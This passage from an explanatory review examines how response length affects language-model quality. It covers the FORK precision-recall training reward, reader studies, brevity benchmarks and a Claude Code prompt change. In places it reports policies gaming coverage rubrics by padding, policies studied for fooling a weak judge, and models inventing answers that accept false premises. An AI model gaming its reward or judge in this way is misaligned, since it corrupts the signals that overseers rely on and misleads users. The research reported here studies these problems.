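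The coverage reward did unusually badly here, which makes the contrast look larger. In one published example, the policy trained on coverage answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off as Qwen, and then starts again three times. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy wrote 5,778 characters on average after similar training, and judges without a rubric preferred it in more than 3.1 per cent of comparisons. FORK's win rate of 68.0 per cent against the original model is the fairer measure of its performance.

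FORK limited the padding but did not eliminate it. Its responses were still 45 per cent longer than the original model's, and GPT-5.4 rated them 4.49 out of 7 for conciseness, compared with 5.58 for the original model and 1.14 for the model trained on coverage. FORK's responses beat the original model's overall because they were more complete and safer, while ratings for factual correctness and relevance were about the same.

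The results also held on other data. On HealthBench, FORK's win rate was 74.1 per cent and the coverage reward's was 7.1 per cent, while their recall was almost the same. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, a policy trained on science prompts with β at 1.25 won 67.1 per cent of comparisons and the coverage reward won 16.1 per cent. But the policy's recall was 58.9 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for the coverage reward, a larger drop than on the health questions. The lost coverage may matter more here, because breadth is much of what readers want from a survey of research.

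### Why a general criterion does so little

Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one requiring every part of the response to be necessary, with nothing repeated, padded or off the subject. The win rate rose only from 3.1 to 4.3 per cent, and the policy met even fewer of the rubrics' own absence-based criteria than it did with the coverage reward alone.

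A single criterion against unneeded content is probably too blunt. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed average about 26 criteria, so the others can easily outweigh it. A response also fails it with just one unneeded sentence, and fifty more don't lower the score further. If every response that the policy writes to a prompt fails, they all get the same score on this criterion, and training can't use it to favour a slightly padded response over a heavily padded one.

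Increasing the weight of existing prohibitions didn't help much either, with a win rate of 8.5 per cent. A rubric that forbids invented eligibility rules doesn't penalize a third paragraph on pollen, however heavily the prohibition is weighted.

FORK's precision falls a little with every unneeded unit, so the policy always gains by cutting one. Fan and Yoon also use a graded measure, but apply it to the whole response. They multiply the rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the response's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A response with the worst possible concision still keeps half its reward, so enough extra coverage could outweigh the penalty for padding. Under FORK, very low precision makes the whole score low.

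### Ways to combine precision and coverage

Ryu and colleagues also trained policies on the plain average of precision and recall and on F-scores with different values of β. The figures are percentages for the medical test prompts.

| Combination | Recall | Precision | F1 (average over responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F-score, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F-score, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
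| F-score, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

With the plain average, the policy raised precision, which was easier, and left much of the rubric uncovered. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that training for conciseness alone produced a higher average score than training for the average itself. The harmonic mean made the policy work on both precision and coverage.

At β = 1.25, recall matched the 35.7 per cent reached with the coverage reward alone, but the responses were less than half as long. More than half of the text the policy wrote when trained on the coverage reward alone was therefore unnecessary, at least by the rubric's standards.

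Raising β to 2 gave recall more weight, but recall didn't rise and precision fell by more than 5 points. The policy may already have covered about as much as a model of its size could, so a weaker penalty for padding only added padding. Ryu and colleagues don't determine the best value of β, which may well differ for a stronger model or another kind of request.

### Deciding that a sentence is unnecessary

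Necessity was the hardest thing for the training judge to assess. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 responses. For the judge they chose, the correlations were:

| Judgment | Correlation with the frontier models |
|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.853 |
| Necessity threshold | 0.760 |
| Whether a criterion is met | 0.719 |
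| Factual correctness | 0.703 |
| Necessity of a unit, asked directly | 0.534 |

Necessity also came last for three of the other four candidates. This is why FORK breaks the question of whether a sentence is needed into matching, credit and a threshold, instead of asking the judge directly. But the comparison doesn't cover the matching, which the credits depend on, so the accuracy of the whole procedure is uncertain.

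Ryu and colleagues tested the procedure by deleting units from 40 of the original model's responses, beginning with those FORK had marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40 per cent of the units were gone. When they instead deleted the units that the judge, asked directly, called unnecessary, recall declined steadily. The result is weaker support than it looks, because the test is close to circular. FORK marks units as unnecessary when they contribute little to the rubric, so deleting them should have little effect on the rubric score, even though a reader might miss them.

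Comparing the methods in training is a better test. The policy trained with the direct question instead of the credit rule had a win rate of 44.0 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for the full method. But under a second set of judging instructions, the two were almost level, at 84.6 and 84.8 per cent. One of the simpler versions, which writes precision criteria for each prompt before training, reached 88.6 per cent. The evidence that measuring precision in some way helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular measure.

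The size of a unit also matters. In the version with the direct question, counting lines instead of sentences as units raised the average response length from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and lowered the win rate from 44.0 to 37.8 per cent. The penalty applies per unit, so a policy can fit more words into a longer unit without increasing the penalty. To a lesser extent, a policy could do the same with sentences by adding padding to one that earns credit, as with the conciseness scores for summaries.

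All of these training results come from a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only to study how policies fool a weak judge. A stronger model might find better ways to satisfy a rubric with a short response, or to exploit FORK.

The most serious weakness is that FORK treats any unit that meets no rubric criterion as waste, even if it is useful. In their instructions for one of the simpler versions, Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that units without credit may be qualifiers, examples or "relevant points the rubric did not ask for", but the final method has no way to exempt them.

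Suppose someone asks how to come off a medicine over eight weeks, and the rubric lists the doses but omits what to do if withdrawal symptoms appear. A response has ten units, all necessary and correct, and covers 80 per cent of the rubric, so its F-score with β at 1 is 0.89. Adding one sentence about withdrawal symptoms lowers precision to 10/11 and the F-score to 0.85, so training with FORK teaches the policy to leave that sentence out. Under the coverage reward, adding it would not have changed the score.

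Ryu and colleagues' results don't suggest that this happened often enough to make responses worse overall. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's responses 6.06 out of 7 for safety, against 5.46 for the original model's, and 5.73 against 4.83 for completeness. But averages from a single judge could easily hide a missing warning in a few responses. Ryu and colleagues also didn't ask patients or doctors what they would have wanted to keep.

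## What readers gain and lose when answers are shortened

Some researchers have asked or observed readers, but their results don't all support the same length. People may like a long answer without reading all of it, or understand an answer that is wrong, so evidence about what they prefer doesn't necessarily show what helps them.

### What people ask for and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities of a response, such as factuality and fluency. They then held several conversations and scored every answer from 1 to 100. Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same message. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

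The survey had no question about length, but length was among the features that people rewarded most. Together with formatting and refusals, it was at least as closely related to the scores as the text features Chen and colleagues designed to represent the seven surveyed qualities. But the median response was only 57 words long, so people may not prefer longer responses when the responses already run to hundreds of words.

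People's written comments predicted how much they rewarded length, but their survey priorities didn't. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their scores, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Individuals differed consistently in this weight, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's taste well. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11. A chatbot should therefore probably rely on what a user has asked for rather than guess their taste from a few ratings.

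*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) suggests that preferences may also change with the task. It describes an assistant that adapted its responses to the user's expertise while the user took a test. Afterwards, without the stress of the test, four novices compared adapted and ordinary responses to three or four of their own questions. They liked the extra context and explanation in the adapted versions, but four people are too few to support a rule about how much novices want to read. The paper suggests that users should be able to switch between lengths.

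People can also value text they only skim. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people put health questions to two versions of a chatbot. They were more likely to scan its long answers for relevant information than participants in an earlier part of the research, who more often read whole answers. When asked, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. But one version also asked questions about the user's situation, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. The others said they hadn't always noticed the questions or hadn't thought them essential. The length of the answers led some of these readers to miss questions, which a preference rating wouldn't reveal.

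### What students understood next

In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after a student was confused. Students in an undergraduate artificial intelligence course could ask a tutor based on GPT-4o mini for programming help. Among 16,851 exchanges, a language model found 1,718 in which one of 152 students repeated a question, rephrased it or made the same mistake again. It then labelled the student's next message for signs of understanding or further confusion.

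After longer replies from the tutor, students were less likely to show understanding and more likely to be confused again. Replies that contained an analogy, a comparison or a worked example did better. The link with length holds after accounting for these features, so this evidence suggests that the best reply is short but includes an example.

Sharmin and colleagues didn't control the length of the replies, and harder questions may produce both longer replies and more confusion. They also counted students as understanding only if they said "I see" or applied the idea correctly in their next message, which would miss any who understood and moved on to another topic. They call for controlled studies before anyone treats the result as design advice.

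*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between length and difficulty in real conversations. In conversations about finance, the relationship between length and requests for clarification depended on how information-dense and readable the response was. This is plausible because one way to shorten an explanation is to remove the steps that connect its ideas. A 60-word answer full of undefined terms may be harder to follow than a 120-word answer that defines them.

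### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Readers may also treat length as a sign that an answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

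For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanation but not the answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The stated confidence also varied between sure, somewhat sure and not sure.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance. Guessing would give 0.50.

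The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. Their internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure of separating right from wrong answers, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An "I am not sure" that matched the model's confidence was therefore more useful for this purpose than another 80 words of explanation, and cutting it to save space makes the answer worse.

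Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. They chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. An expert who can check each step might learn much more from a long explanation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. With a more accurate model, readers' extra confidence would more often be justified.

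### Summaries that leave out the limits of a finding

Shortening can also make a true statement too broad. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on whom a result applies to, restating a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

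One abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary is shorter, but a doctor reading it can't tell the dose, what the drug was compared with, or how long the trial lasted.

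Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained one when the prompt only asked for a summary and when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

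Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they differ enough that the figures are a poor guide to any newer model.

Brevity alone doesn't explain the models' broad conclusions. For the 100 medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect. Some of the models' changes also didn't save space. Where an abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, DeepSeek wrote "is associated".

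Peters and Chin-Yee compared texts and didn't test what readers concluded from them. They also didn't vary summary length, so their results can't show how many limits a tighter word count would remove. But the results do point to a weakness in scoring against key facts. If the list for the diabetes trial includes the benefit but not the trial's 26-week length, the broad summary loses no points, while a separate sentence stating that length counts as padding.

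### What a request for brevity does to accuracy

Phare (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, includes questions based on satirical articles. A model passes if it doesn't present the satire as fact. One example in the judges' instructions asks for the name of the first canine president of the United States. The researchers gave each of 17 models about 430 of these tests with a neutral instruction and 446 with an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". Three language models judged the responses by majority vote.

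Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by up to 20 per cent. In the other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Dora (2025), writing for Giskard in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that rebutting a false premise usually takes more words than accepting it, because the model has to identify the error and explain it. A name answers the question about the canine president in one or two words, so a model under pressure to be brief may invent one rather than give an answer that seems unhelpful.

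This may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested it. Lack of space can't be the whole reason, because "No dog has been president" is only five words long and would pass, as would a statement that the model has no information about such an event. The instruction may instead suggest that the user expects a name, date or number. Adding "say so if the question is mistaken" to the request for brevity would help separate the two explanations. If models then passed as often as they do with the neutral instruction, that would show that length wasn't the obstacle.

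Newer models may still have this weakness. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were little or no better at resisting false information than models from the same companies 18 months earlier. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking claims put to them directly, but not at noticing a false premise inside a question. Berenstein doesn't report separate results for neutral instructions and instructions to be brief, so we don't know whether asking for brevity still makes models less resistant to false information.

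In other tests, brevity helped large models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 open models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of them, small models did better than large ones. Hakim gave these 115 problems to seven of the models again with a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 per cent, while the small models' fell from 84.4 to 81.3 per cent. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

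The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, and some of those failures would disappear after almost any change to the prompt, just as students chosen because of one bad mark tend to do better on the next test. The 115 problems are also only 7.7 per cent of the total. Overall accuracy would rise by about two points if the limit had no effect on the other problems, but nobody has checked whether it would make those results worse.

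The limit didn't help on every kind of problem. On a set of reading questions, the large models remained about 24 points behind the small ones. Hakim suggests that those questions require connecting several sentences of a passage, so the extra words are useful. Asking for a final answer with no working lowered accuracy for both large and small models. These older models work out a problem in the same text that the user reads, so cutting the response also cuts the working. A model with separate hidden reasoning might lose less.

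Automatic scores can also make brevity look better than it is. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and scored each answer by how well the documents supported it. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones on average, but verbose answers scored higher after the scores were adjusted for length. The paper concludes that concise answers have an advantage because they make fewer claims that a judge could reject. This advantage matters when comparing how well two systems use their documents, but a reader is still better off with fewer unsupported claims, provided that the answer hasn't left out the claim they needed.

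### Padding when the model is uncertain

Correcting a false premise can take extra words, but Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* that longer answers to simple factual questions were less accurate. They gave 14 models five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

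The table shows the average share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the models' responses.

| Questions about | Concise responses | Verbose responses |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Several long documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact placed in the middle of 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Academic subjects | 65.8% | 53.1% |

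Verbose responses scored about 12 points lower on average than concise ones, even though a longer response has more chances to include the right words. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose responses scored nine points higher than its concise ones on the questions about several long documents.

Zhang and colleagues found that some models repeated the question, while others listed several possible answers or replied vaguely. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote "It is very large" instead of giving the number, 3,029. They call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

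They also measured uncertainty, using word probabilities for open models and the variation between repeated answers for a closed model. Longer responses were more uncertain for all four models tested. An uncertain model spreads probability more evenly across possible first words, instead of strongly favoring one informative word, so it may begin with a safe but uninformative one. Such a word usually can't end the sentence, so the response gets longer.

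The team's choice of questions may explain part of the gap. Every question had a short correct answer, so a correct response could easily be brief, while a wrong one could be any length. Difficult questions could also cause both the errors and the extra words. In either case, cutting a padded answer to three words would remove a sign of the model's uncertainty without making the answer right.

Verbosity can be a useful sign that a question should go to a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues had a small model answer first, then sent the question to a stronger one if the response was verbose. When Mistral 7B passed questions to GPT-4o this way, 16 per cent of the final responses were verbose, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Yet people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment became more confident as explanations got longer. The two studies cover very different lengths, but readers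 who take length as evidence of knowledge could be misled most when the model is padding.

The findings about false premises and padding are compatible because shortening an answer can remove both a rebuttal the reader needs and a repeated question that adds nothing. Neither a request to "be brief" nor a length penalty in training distinguishes between the two. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, such a penalty also lowered accuracy on factual questions.

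### A word limit that made coding worse

Developers have to choose a default length before they know what a user will ask. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a choice that went wrong in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was verbose, which made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. It tried to reduce the verbosity through training, interface changes and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request.

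One line in that prompt limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and its final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. After users complained about Claude Code, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

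Anthropic traced the complaints to the limit and two other changes, both of which began in March: a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. It also says that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. The company doesn't explain how a limit on visible text affected the code. The notes between actions may help the agent keep track of its work, in which case they are useful even if the user never reads them.

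The exception for tasks that needed more detail didn't prevent the drop. The model had to decide which tasks those were, and a model that misjudges this will cut necessary detail while following the instruction. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.
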